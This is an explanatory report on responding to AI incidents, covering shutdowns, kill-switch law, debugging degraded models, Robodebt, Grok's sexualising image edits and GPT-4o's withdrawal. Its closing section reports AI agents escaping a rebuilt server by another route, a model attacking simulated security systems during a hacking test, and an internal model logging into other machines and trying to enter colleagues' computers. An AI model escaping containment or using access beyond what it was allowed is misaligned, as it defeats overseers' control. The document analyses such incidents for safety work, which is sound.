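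Releasing a held queue can cause a second incident, as it did at OpenAI on 4 March 2026. A protective mechanism called a circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computing power to models (OpenAI, 2026). Other programs kept adding changes to the queue based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the changes all ran at once and took several inference engines out of service. Several models had errors and delays for about half an hour, until engineers reassigned the machines by hand. The manufacturer should likewise block new entries to its queue, check each payment against the current invoices, and release the payments in small batches.

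### What a shutdown breaks

A sudden stop can leave a task half done. If a clinic's agent moves appointments by cancelling the old one and then booking the new one, a stop between the two steps leaves the patient with no appointment. Booking first would be safer, since a stop would then leave the patient with two. The NCSC advises telling agents when to stop and ask for human approval, according to DIGIT. These points are good places for an orderly pause, but an agent that ignores its other instructions will ignore these too.

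Other software may depend on the system without its owners knowing. For example, a hotel chain that switches off the model it uses to translate guests' messages may find that its booking site waits for a translation and never confirms a room. A planned ten-minute shutdown at a quiet hour is an easy way to discover such dependencies.

Some users need the service urgently. A blind person may be relying on an app to describe a street crossing, and someone in distress may be in the middle of a conversation with a chatbot. An error message is not enough for either of them, so the shutdown plan should include a message that explains what has happened and where to get help. This message should come from a system that stays up when the model goes down.

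Automatic protections can also cut off legitimate users. On 23 July 2026, failed maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted ChatGPT and other services. OpenAI (2026) reports that service had begun to recover by 11:16 a.m., but the provider's defences against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a service) then caused a second disruption. Full recovery took about three more hours.

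The harm to unaffected customers depends largely on how selectively the supplier can shut the system down. Suppose a supplier's model serves 2,000 businesses and is doing a total of $20,000 of harm an hour in three of them. Each business loses $50 for every hour without the model. Switching it off everywhere costs $100,000 an hour, five times the harm, so under the stopping rule the supplier would leave it on even if the harm were certain. Switching it off for only the three costs $150 an hour, so leaving aside one-off costs, a suspicion of just under 1% would be enough to justify it. A company that can only switch the model off everywhere will tend to wait, while the harm to the three businesses continues.

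Responders still need a way to shut down broadly when they don't know where the harm is coming from. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cut off its frontier models from every job in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then examined the jobs one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, while others had to change first. OpenAI had just learned that it could not tell which jobs were harmless, so the pause also delayed a good deal of harmless research.

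### Legal powers to order a shutdown

A company may be unwilling to use its switch, or may never have built one. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 and still in committee in early September, addresses both problems. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown and require AI companies to keep a working way to halt, slow or suspend their models, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website.

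A supporter quoted in the article wants Congress to pass the bill this year because of what advanced closed-weight models are already doing. Such a law could work best for these models because their developers keep the weights to themselves, and a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

The bill's duty to maintain a switch is easier to defend than its power to order a shutdown. The duty leaves the decision with the company, which should be able to stop its own model whatever the law requires. The power is more debatable because the secretary would depend on the company for most of the facts, and an order against a whole model could cut off thousands of customers unaffected by the incident. But a company that bears little of the harm has a weak incentive to stop, and without this power nobody outside the company could make it do so. Where the switch can shut down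 a particular service or use separately, the secretary could keep the power but limit the order to that service or use, which would cut off fewer unaffected customers.

The European Commission's existing power over general-purpose models comes from Article 93 of the AI Act. The Next Web presents this as the same authority that the American bill would create, but Article 93 concerns the EU market, so a model withdrawn there could keep running in other countries and inside the company that made it. Outsiders also can't judge how quickly the power works, or whether the Commission has ever used it, because the EU's AI Office publishes nothing about it.

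## Finding the cause

After responders contain the harm, they still need to find its cause, or the harm may return when they restore the system. Finding the cause can take minutes if the fault produces visible errors. On 27 November 2026, requests to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 began to fail unusually often. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records that the company had identified the cause by 10:34 UTC and deployed a fix by 10:40. In two other Anthropic incidents, Claude kept answering but gave worse answers, and more than six weeks passed between the first fault and the last fix in each case.

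### Why the search is slow when nothing has crashed

A crash usually leaves an error message, and the same input will often crash the program again. However, a model may not repeat a bad answer when engineers resend the same request.

The fault may affect only some users, depending on which machine handles the request, which version of the app they have, or how long the conversation is. Everyone else will report that the system works for them. Engineers may be among them, because they often use an internal version with different settings.

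The company keeps changing the system while it looks for the cause. If it releases several changes a week, almost any rise in complaints will closely follow one of them, and two faults that start on different days can look like one inconsistent fault.

Privacy rules limit what a company's engineers can see. At Anthropic, internal controls restrict when engineers can open a conversation, especially one the user hasn't reported. Anthropic's *Data usage* says the routine measurements from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, include no code or file paths. These limits protect customers, and a company should not drop them to make debugging easier, but they can make a complaint without a transcript impossible to investigate.

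### The procedure

1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the logs, prompts, outputs, software versions and settings before anyone changes the system or the records expire.
2. Fix a set of failing cases. Save the exact requests that went wrong, with their conversation history, and some similar ones that went right. Run each many times to learn how often it fails.
3. List every change since the estimated onset, including changes to settings, prompts, hardware, traffic routing and experiments. Start the list well before the first complaint.
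4. Test the changes one at a time on the saved cases, and keep everything else the same.
5. Compare affected and unaffected traffic by machine type, app version, region and length of conversation.
6. Confirm the cause in isolation. In a test copy, remove the suspected change and check that the failures stop, then restore it and check that they return.

The team should suspend deletion of records at once, as far as its contracts and privacy law allow, because the most useful records, those from before the harm began, expire first. Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' Claude Code data for 30 days, and some customers arrange for it to keep none. Claude Code also deletes the transcripts on a user's own computer after 30 days unless the user changes the setting. If a team with the same 30-day limit opens an investigation 25 days after the harm began, it has only five days of records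 from before then, and it loses the oldest of those days every day.

Engineers can search a long list of changes by repeatedly halving it. *BISCEPTER* (2026) describes the method: engineers start with a good version and a later bad one, test a version between them, and keep the part of the history where good turns to bad. If they test the middle version each time, they can search 64 changes in six tests. This works only if every version before the fault passes the test and every later one fails it. *Time Travel* (2025) argues that real histories rarely meet this condition, partly because tests give inconsistent results. If a fault appears in one answer in 50, a single test of a bad version will pass 98% of the time and misdirect the search. Engineers would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

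### Two faults at the same time

In a variation on the pharmacy example, the supplier's new model confuses adult and child doses. Two days later, an engineer shortens the prompt and accidentally removes the patient's age. Either fault alone makes the chatbot recommend adult doses for children. The team has saved 200 questions about doses, 30 of them about children.

| Model | Prompt | Wrong answers out of 200 |
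|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 2 |
| New | Old | 28 |
| Old | New | 29 |
| New | New | 30 |

The team restores the old model, sees errors fall only from 30 to 29, and rules out the model. It then puts the new model back and restores the old prompt. Errors fall to 28, so it rules out the prompt too. Both conclusions are wrong, even though the team made the comparisons carefully. A binary search would find the older fault, but removing that fault alone would still leave 29 errors.

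The team would have found both faults by starting from the last good version and adding each change separately. That method can miss a fault that appears only when two changes combine, so the team should also start from the current version and remove each change separately. For ten changes, the two rounds take 22 tests, including one of each starting version, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

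### Anthropic's infrastructure faults, August–September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Models | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | Released 4 September, complete by 18 September |
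| Output corruption | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rolled back by 2 September |
| Token-selection error | 25 or 26 August (the post gives both) | The most likely next token sometimes disappeared from consideration | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back from 4 September, on Opus 3 on 12 September |

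The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one misrouted message. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a long run of poor answers while others had none. Anthropic does not report what share of traffic the other two faults affected.

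Anthropic could not tell the early complaints from normal variation, and opened its investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the fault began. The fault affected 0.8% of one model's requests, so it added few complaints to those that a service with millions of users receives every day. The complaints were also hard to compare. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) describes a mix of detailed bug reports and general statements that Claude "has gotten much worse".

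The company's evaluations also missed the decline, possibly because too few requests were affected to lower the average score much. Suppose Claude solves 70% of test problems on the right servers and 50% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-problem test by about 1.4 points. Even if 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average falls by only 3.2 points. Another reason, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that checks only the final result misses them.

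Complaints jumped on 29 August, and staff did not immediately connect them to the traffic change, which had seemed routine. Connecting them would have helped staff contain the problem, since reversing the change would probably have cut the misrouted share back towards 0.8%. But it would also have pointed them to the wrong cause, because the routing error was already more than three weeks old.

The third fault had existed even longer. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a problem that occasionally dropped the most likely token. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler (the program that translates code for the chips). That bug depended on factors such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so trying to observe it could change the result.

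Anthropic may have fixed the output corruption on Opus 4.1 days before it applied the same fix to Sonnet 4. Willison quotes a status notice saying that Opus 4.1 performed worse for 56.5 hours from 25 August, after an update that Anthropic then rolled back. The dates match the output corruption, which continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days, so the two problems may have been the same fault.

### Claude Code's product changes, March–April 2026

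The second incident came from three changes to the software around the model, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | Released | Purpose | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 7 April |
| Clearing of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | Faster, cheaper return to a session | Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
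| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April | Less wordy answers | One evaluation showed a 3% drop | 20 April |

The first change was a deliberate tradeoff, so a search for a bug would have found nothing. In tests, the new default had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits, and Anthropic told users about it. Most users kept it, but enough complained that the company decided it had made the wrong choice.

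The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The repeated clearing also prevented the service from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes used up customers' allowances faster. The bug therefore probably caused two complaints that had seemed separate. It had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

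The word limits had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found the damage by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. The limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so adding them alone to an older prompt might not have revealed the problem.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user still found the instructions in the prompt after the announced reversal, and that the user's workaround improved the output. InfoQ takes the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the workaround countered five behaviours at once.

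Customers tried to find the cause themselves. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) analysed 6,852 session files and blamed the decline on a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users, because the two coincided. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display. The timing was poor evidence because benvanik had also started running more sessions at once, going from one to three in February to sometimes ten or more in March. Most of the January logs, which would have made a better baseline, were gone.

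One result in the analysis is still unexplained. Until 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited. In the week of 16 February it read only 2.8, though none of Anthropic's three causes had begun by then. A new model released that month, with a different way of deciding how long to reason, might explain the drop, or benvanik's own work might have changed.

Both incidents lowered quality but did not cause severe harm. Developers lost time and money, and some cancelled their subscriptions. The most worrying claims concern insecure code, but the evidence is mixed. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites a security executive whose team measured a 47% fall in code quality. It also reports results from the security firm Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks, almost the same as the 51% for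 the older Opus 4.1. Taking six weeks to find the cause would matter far more if the system were recommending medicines.

### Whether the improvements of 2025 helped

In September 2025, Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguished working systems from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service and to build tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

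Anthropic appears to have done some of this. In 2026, it could confirm immediately that its API (the interface through which other software uses Claude) and the systems that run the model were unaffected. Better checks of the live service should make that possible, although Anthropic did not credit them in its April post. Claude Code can now also ask users for permission to upload a session's transcript. Anthropic says feedback reports and reproducible examples ultimately allowed it to find the 2026 faults.

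The investigation also began sooner, in early March, within days of the first change. But the improvements did little to shorten the incident. The routing error of 2025 lasted 30 days before Anthropic released a fix, and the lower reasoning effort of 2026 lasted 34. The new checks seem to have protected the part of the service that failed in 2025, but the next faults arose in the application around it. Anthropic's early replies to users did not help either. Nolan reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejects the charge that it lacked transparency.

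Anthropic also released the word limits while it was still investigating complaints, which added a third fault to the two it had just dealt with. A team should postpone optional changes until it understands why quality has fallen. If it can't postpone a new model, it can at least release the accompanying prompt changes separately.

The company's April 2026 promises fit the second incident more closely. It promised to run broad evaluations of every change to Claude Code's system prompt, slow the release of changes that might reduce intelligence, and have more staff use the exact public version. Wider staff use might not have exposed the reasoning bug, because one of the experiments hid it in most sessions even when engineers tested public versions.

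### Containing the harm without losing the evidence

A rollback ends the harm but can remove the conditions engineers need to reproduce the fault. Anthropic never reproduced the token-selection error on Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back as a precaution. This was the right choice for its users, even though it left open whether Sonnet 4 had the fault.

The team can keep more evidence if, before rolling back, it copies the faulty version and its settings to isolated machines and runs the saved requests there. It should also record the load, because the compiler bug appeared only when the chips processed certain numbers of requests together, and a lightly loaded test machine might never have triggered it. If making the copy would take hours and people are getting hurt, the team should roll back first.

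The rollback can also test what caused the harm if the team writes down beforehand what it expects. A service with little spare capacity has to move its traffic in stages, which creates a comparison without extra delay. Suppose the team moves a random fifth of requests to the old version, and harmful answers there fall from 20 per 1,000 to 2 while the rate for the other requests stays at 20. The cause is almost certainly something the rollback changed. If both groups stay at 20, the team learns early that it needs another remedy. But if the team knows which requests are most dangerous, it should move those first, even though this weakens the comparison.

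Even a clear fall in harm after a rollback does not identify the cause, because the rollback may have undone dozens of changes and also restarted the servers. Engineers still have to test the changes and the restart separately in an isolated copy of the system. They should never put customers back on a harmful version to confirm a theory.

### Closing an incident without a single cause

In autumn 2025, users complained that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an unusually thorough investigation. OpenAI moved all its staff to the public version and removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off. A full-time team then tested one hypothesis after another, and ran evaluations on each type of hardware and each recent version.

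The team found several small problems but no single large fault. Some older machines performed slightly worse, accuracy fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation, and a bug that could make answers switch language affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team concluded that a combination of these problems and changes in how people used Codex was responsible.

That list missed a fault that Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces to a version released on 1 October 2025. A security measure removed settings that some programs needed to find their fast mathematical libraries, so they used slow ones without warning. Fitch reports slowdowns of 11 to 300 times for affected users. The account is partly an advertisement for Fitch's skills, but OpenAI accepts in its *fix* of January 2026 that the measure could cause significant performance problems. The fault cannot explain the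 first complaints, which began around a launch on 15 September.

OpenAI had tested the version that introduced this fault and seen no decline, probably because its test machines did not have the affected set-up. Users had also reported that tasks took much longer, even though the company's overall measure of response times was improving. An average can improve while a small group's experience gets much worse, so OpenAI needed to run separate tests on the kind of machine those users had.

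Some incidents do have several causes, and a team that insists on one may search forever or blame whichever it found first. It can reasonably close an incident with a list of contributing factors if:

- the harm rate has returned to normal and stayed there long enough for monitoring to detect a relapse
- removing each factor measurably improves the saved cases
- the factors together explain most of the rise and every large group of complaints
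- the evidence is safe, and someone is responsible for reopening the case if the harm returns

If harmful answers rose from 10 to 50 per 1,000 and the known factors account for 35 of the extra 40, the team may decide to leave the remaining five unexplained. It should not do so if those five could kill someone, or if they all involve the same group of users.

Investigators can close one part of an incident and keep looking for others. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that on 9 September the company declared two faults resolved but continued to investigate. Three days later it found that the second fault had also affected Opus 3.

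## When the harm comes from the design itself

An investigation may find nothing broken because the system does what its owner specified and the specification itself harms people. The insurer whose model refuses claims for long hospital stays is an example. The owner may deny that there is an incident, and if nobody else can open one, the exposure window can last for years.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

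Robodebt is the common name for an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency now responsible for welfare payments. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023.

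A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the government took its income figures from annual tax records. The scheme divided the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and recalculated the benefit using that average. The government treated the difference as a debt unless the person could prove otherwise.

Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman works for half the year, loses her job and claims the benefit for the other half.

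| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $500 |
| Earnings assumed by averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on that assumption | None claimed | $50 |

She was entitled to all of the $6,500 she received. Averaging implies that she should have received only $650, so she gets a bill for $5,850. She reported her income truthfully, and the arithmetic is correct.

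Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same every fortnight. But many people claim benefits because they have lost a job or their hours vary, so the method was least reliable for the people the scheme pursued. The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 financial year, and some people had to look for payslips more than five years old. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor consistent with the law on calculating income.

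### Why the warnings did not stop it

The first warning came before the scheme began, and others followed for years.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging does not fit the legislation | The proposal goes to cabinet with a statement that no new law is needed |
| Early 2017 | Recipients, welfare groups and the press report false debts | The government changes its letters and website but keeps averaging |
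| From March 2017 | Tribunal members rule that averaging cannot prove a debt | Officials do not appeal, and continue the scheme |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticises the scheme's fairness but does not settle whether it is lawful | Ministers cite the report in the scheme's defence |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice finds averaging unlawful | The department never obtains a final version |

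The government had a financial reason to continue because its 2015 budget counted on more than A$1 billion in savings from the scheme. One department ran the scheme and another was responsible for the legislation, which also made it easier for each to leave the legal question alone. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the preface in which Holmes remarks on how little interest officials took in whether the scheme was legal.

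Officials were able to ignore the tribunal rulings, which should have been the hardest warning to dismiss, because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level and the government avoided a public ruling by not appealing. They could drop one person's debt and use the same calculation on the next person. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme survived numerous such decisions and several official inquiries. Outside supervision was also weak. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal blog, notes the report's damning comments on the offices of the ombudsman and the information commissioner, although officials had also given the ombudsman an incomplete picture.

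Some findings about individuals remain in dispute. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects that finding. APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, records in an overview of the inquiry that he apologised for the scheme in June 2020, when he was prime minister.

Two recipients finally forced the government to act by suing with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The government dropped Madeleine Masterton's debt, which left the court with little to decide in her case. During the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the solicitor-general advised that the scheme was unlawful. On 19 November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and eight days later the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that Amato's debt was invalid.

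The scheme raised an average of about A$33 million a month in unlawful debts from July 2015 to November 2019. At that rate, it raised roughly A$1 billion after the first tribunal rulings of March 2017, though the actual pace varied. Money is only part of the harm. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

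A pause would have done little harm by comparison. People who really had been overpaid would still have owed the money a few months later, so c in the stopping rule was small, and a modest doubt about averaging was enough to justify suspending it. A pause also wouldn't have been technically difficult, because the November 2019 restriction ended only one use of one figure. The government could have imposed that restriction at any time in the previous four years.

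### Grok's image editing and its restrictions

xAI restricted its chatbot Grok within days of a public outcry, but each restriction left part of the harmful feature available. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, is Elon Musk's AI company and also owns the social network X. Users of X could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok posted the result in public. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, report that interest exploded on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, against 311,762 in the nine days before.

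It is debatable whether this was a malfunction. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) attributes the images to weak guardrails, and a company can reasonably call a missing safeguard a defect. But Grok was editing pictures as users asked, and xAI had deliberately given it a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content the previous August, according to TechSpot. Responders did not need to settle this, because xAI could have switched off all editing of photos of people while it decided what to allow.

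It chose narrower measures instead.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January | Only paying users can get images from Grok's account on X | Undress people for a fee on X, or free on Grok's website |
| 14 January | The account refuses to edit pictures of real people in revealing clothing; X blocks users from generating such images where they are illegal | Get leotards and one-piece swimsuits on X, or use the separate app and website |
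| January, exact date unclear | The separate Grok service blocks images of real people in revealing clothing | Sometimes get sexualised images anyway |
| By 14 October | UK users cannot make or view pornographic images on the separate service | Make them in other countries, unless other rules apply |

Conger and colleagues date the first restriction to 8 January, while Futurism gives the 9th. The restriction greatly reduced the number of images. Kapoor (2026) explains in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that it was meant to prevent anonymous abuse. A payment record may discourage some people, but it doesn't protect the woman in the photograph from someone who is willing to pay.

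The measures of 14 January applied to subscribers too, and Grok then largely ignored requests for bikini images on X. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, says that xAI restricted the separate Grok app and website around the time Ofcom opened its investigation in January, but Conger and colleagues found on 22 January that both still allowed sexual content. The restriction may have come later or worked badly. Reuters also found that Grok produced sexualised images even when users said that the people shown had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In June, IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) that such material was still on the platform.

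Stopping new images did not remove the old ones. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, which found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Some images that X had removed could still be opened at their direct URLs.

### How fast Grok did harm

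Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, which is about 8,300 an hour over nine days.

The CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 were sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaling these figures up to 4.6 million images gives about 3 million sexualised images (11,400 an hour), including some 23,000 that showed children. The CCDH's count included images of men and children as well as women, and any picture of a person in swimwear. A third estimate, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, was 6,700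 an hour over one day.

The New York Times figure is probably the best of the three because it is conservative and based on the largest set of images. A harm rate of about 8,000 images an hour is therefore reasonable, but the uncertainty is much larger than the sampling error. The CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total includes invented people and perhaps some real people who wanted the picture. If only half of the images in the Times estimate showed real people who had not agreed, the rate would fall to about 4,000 an hour. None of the three estimates covers Grok's app and website, and images made there would add to the total. For the images of children, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before counting any classifier errors.

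AI Forensics published its warning on 5 January, after examining more than 20,000 images. Over the next three days, before the first restriction, Grok would have posted about 600,000 more sexualised images at the Times rate, or 300,000 even at half that rate.

### What xAI said and what regulators have found

X held the users responsible. A spokesperson told reporters that X removes illegal material and suspends accounts, and that anyone who prompts Grok to make such material will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. But punishing users one at a time is a poor way to contain a feature that produces thousands of images an hour. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. That doesn't contradict the CCDH's estimate, because the CCDH's definition did not require nudity.

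Governments could act faster by blocking the service than by proving a breach. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia a day later, and both restored access within about three weeks. In the UK, Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, with no finding on whether X had broken the law. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to have the site blocked. However, a gap in the Online Safety Act prevented it from investigating how the separate Grok service created illegal images.

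California's attorney general also opened an investigation, and the European Commission is examining X under the Digital Services Act, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains. Opening an investigation does not establish a violation, but Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June 2026 that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

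Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect at the start of December. An owner can no longer defend such a tool there as a design choice, but Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced the ones it had.

### When withdrawal hurts the users

Almost nobody outside xAI defended the undressing of strangers, but many of the heaviest users of OpenAI's GPT-4o wanted to keep it. Its responses were still warm after OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic update of April 2025, and some users treated it as a friend. OpenAI withdrew the model without notice on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Users protested that they had lost a companion or a tool their work relied on. OpenAI restored the model for subscribers within days, and Sam Altman, the chief executive,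 admitted that the sudden withdrawal had been a mistake.

Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides or delusions. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning or intent, but these figures don't separate people whom ChatGPT made worse from people who were already ill.

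The harm from withdrawing the model is just as poorly measured. Protests came from the users who cared most. A person who says a chatbot keeps them going may be right, but they may also be describing the dependence that critics worry about. A user's attachment is therefore good evidence that a sudden stop will hurt them, but weak evidence that the model is good for them.

An abrupt withdrawal does a lot of one-off harm (S in the stopping rule) to people who may be fragile. Giving notice reduces that harm but exposes users to the design for longer. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The 0.1% of users who still chose the model each day were probably several hundred thousand people, given ChatGPT's size.

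A company in this position could immediately close the model to new users, add stricter safeguards for existing ones, and help them save their conversations before a fixed end date. It should also direct people in distress to human support. Limiting access to paying subscribers, as OpenAI did in August, is a poor substitute because payment doesn't identify who is at risk, and the people most willing to pay may be the most dependent.

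### Reviewing the decision to operate

When the design itself causes the harm, the review should focus on the decision to operate the system. The owner should have to state in writing who made that decision, what harm they expected and who would bear it, and why they considered it lawful. For Robodebt, an honest statement would have had to include the legal advice of December 2014. X had a duty under EU law to assess the risks its service posed to society, and Vergnolle argues that this duty should have helped prevent the Grok scandal.

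An owner who profits from a system is unlikely to open this review, so the people the system affects need a way to open it themselves. That includes people who never used the system. A woman whose photograph Grok altered, for example, might not have an X account. Staff must then group complaints by the method that caused them, because a hundred disputes over the same calculation are evidence that the calculation may be wrong. While the review runs, the agency should stop collecting the disputed debts.

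The owner and an independent reviewer should agree before launch on what evidence would suspend the system, because people can dispute any result afterwards. For a debt scheme, the reviewer could check 200 randomly chosen debts a month against payslips or bank records, and suspend new debts if more than ten are wrong. If the true error rate is 2%, this check would wrongly stop the scheme about once in 350 months. If it is 10%, the check would catch the problem in the first month about 99% of the time. Debts that nobody can verify should count as unproven, or missing payslips will make the scheme look accurate.

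A second trigger could cover court and tribunal decisions. If a tribunal ruled that the method was unlawful, the agency would have to appeal within 28 days or stop using it. Robodebt continued largely because officials were free to do neither. An image generator would need only a much smaller check. If 41% of Grok's images were sexualised pictures of women, a random sample of 20 would have included about eight on average.

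A serious objection to giving operational staff this power is that an engineer could declare an incident to overturn a lawful policy they dislike. Elected governments may lawfully make policies that leave some people worse off, and insurers may refuse claims that their contracts exclude. A suspension can also hurt those who benefit from the system, and organised opponents could flood the complaints route to force one.

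The objection is right about who should make the final decision, but the harm need not continue until then. Staff could be allowed to pause one specified action for 14 days, and only when the agreed evidence appears. The minister or the company's board would then have to end or extend the pause and publish the reasons. In Australia, staff could have held back debts based only on averages while benefit payments and the search for real overpayments continued. If those in charge publicly confirm a harmful but lawful policy, incident response can do nothing more, and the people harmed by the policy must turn to legislators and voters.

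## Returning to service and reviewing the incident

Once responders have removed the cause, or as many contributing factors as they could find, someone has to decide whether the system can return to unrestricted service. Restoring full service too early brings the harm back, and people may be slower to notice it the second time because they think the problem is over.

### Four tests before a restart

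A team should restart the system only if:

1. it reproduced the harm in the faulty version, and the same tests no longer produce the harm after the fix
2. it looked for related failures, including other routes to the same harm
3. it checked that the monitors detect known examples of the harm
4. a named person, whose targets don't depend on the system, approved the restart in writing

The first test has two halves because a clean result means little if the test could never have produced the harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test with both halves, though it compares two models instead of one model before and after a fix. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents were working on in July 2026, and added simulated security systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack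 them in 56% of runs, and Astra tried in none. The announcement doesn't give the number of runs, and if there were only 30, Astra's true rate could still be almost one in ten.

OpenAI's restart of 7 July failed the second test. According to OpenAI, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, but agents got out by another route about 35 hours later. OpenAI doesn't say whether the three failures influenced its decision to resume. The failures were weak evidence that the server was blocking such attempts, because even if 60% of attempts normally succeeded, three in a row would fail about 6% of the time.

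Replaying old failures is a good way to carry out the third test. Before redeploying an internal model, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of these, which someone outside the team might have rated as more severe, the model logged in to other machines for no good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some that belonged to other employees.

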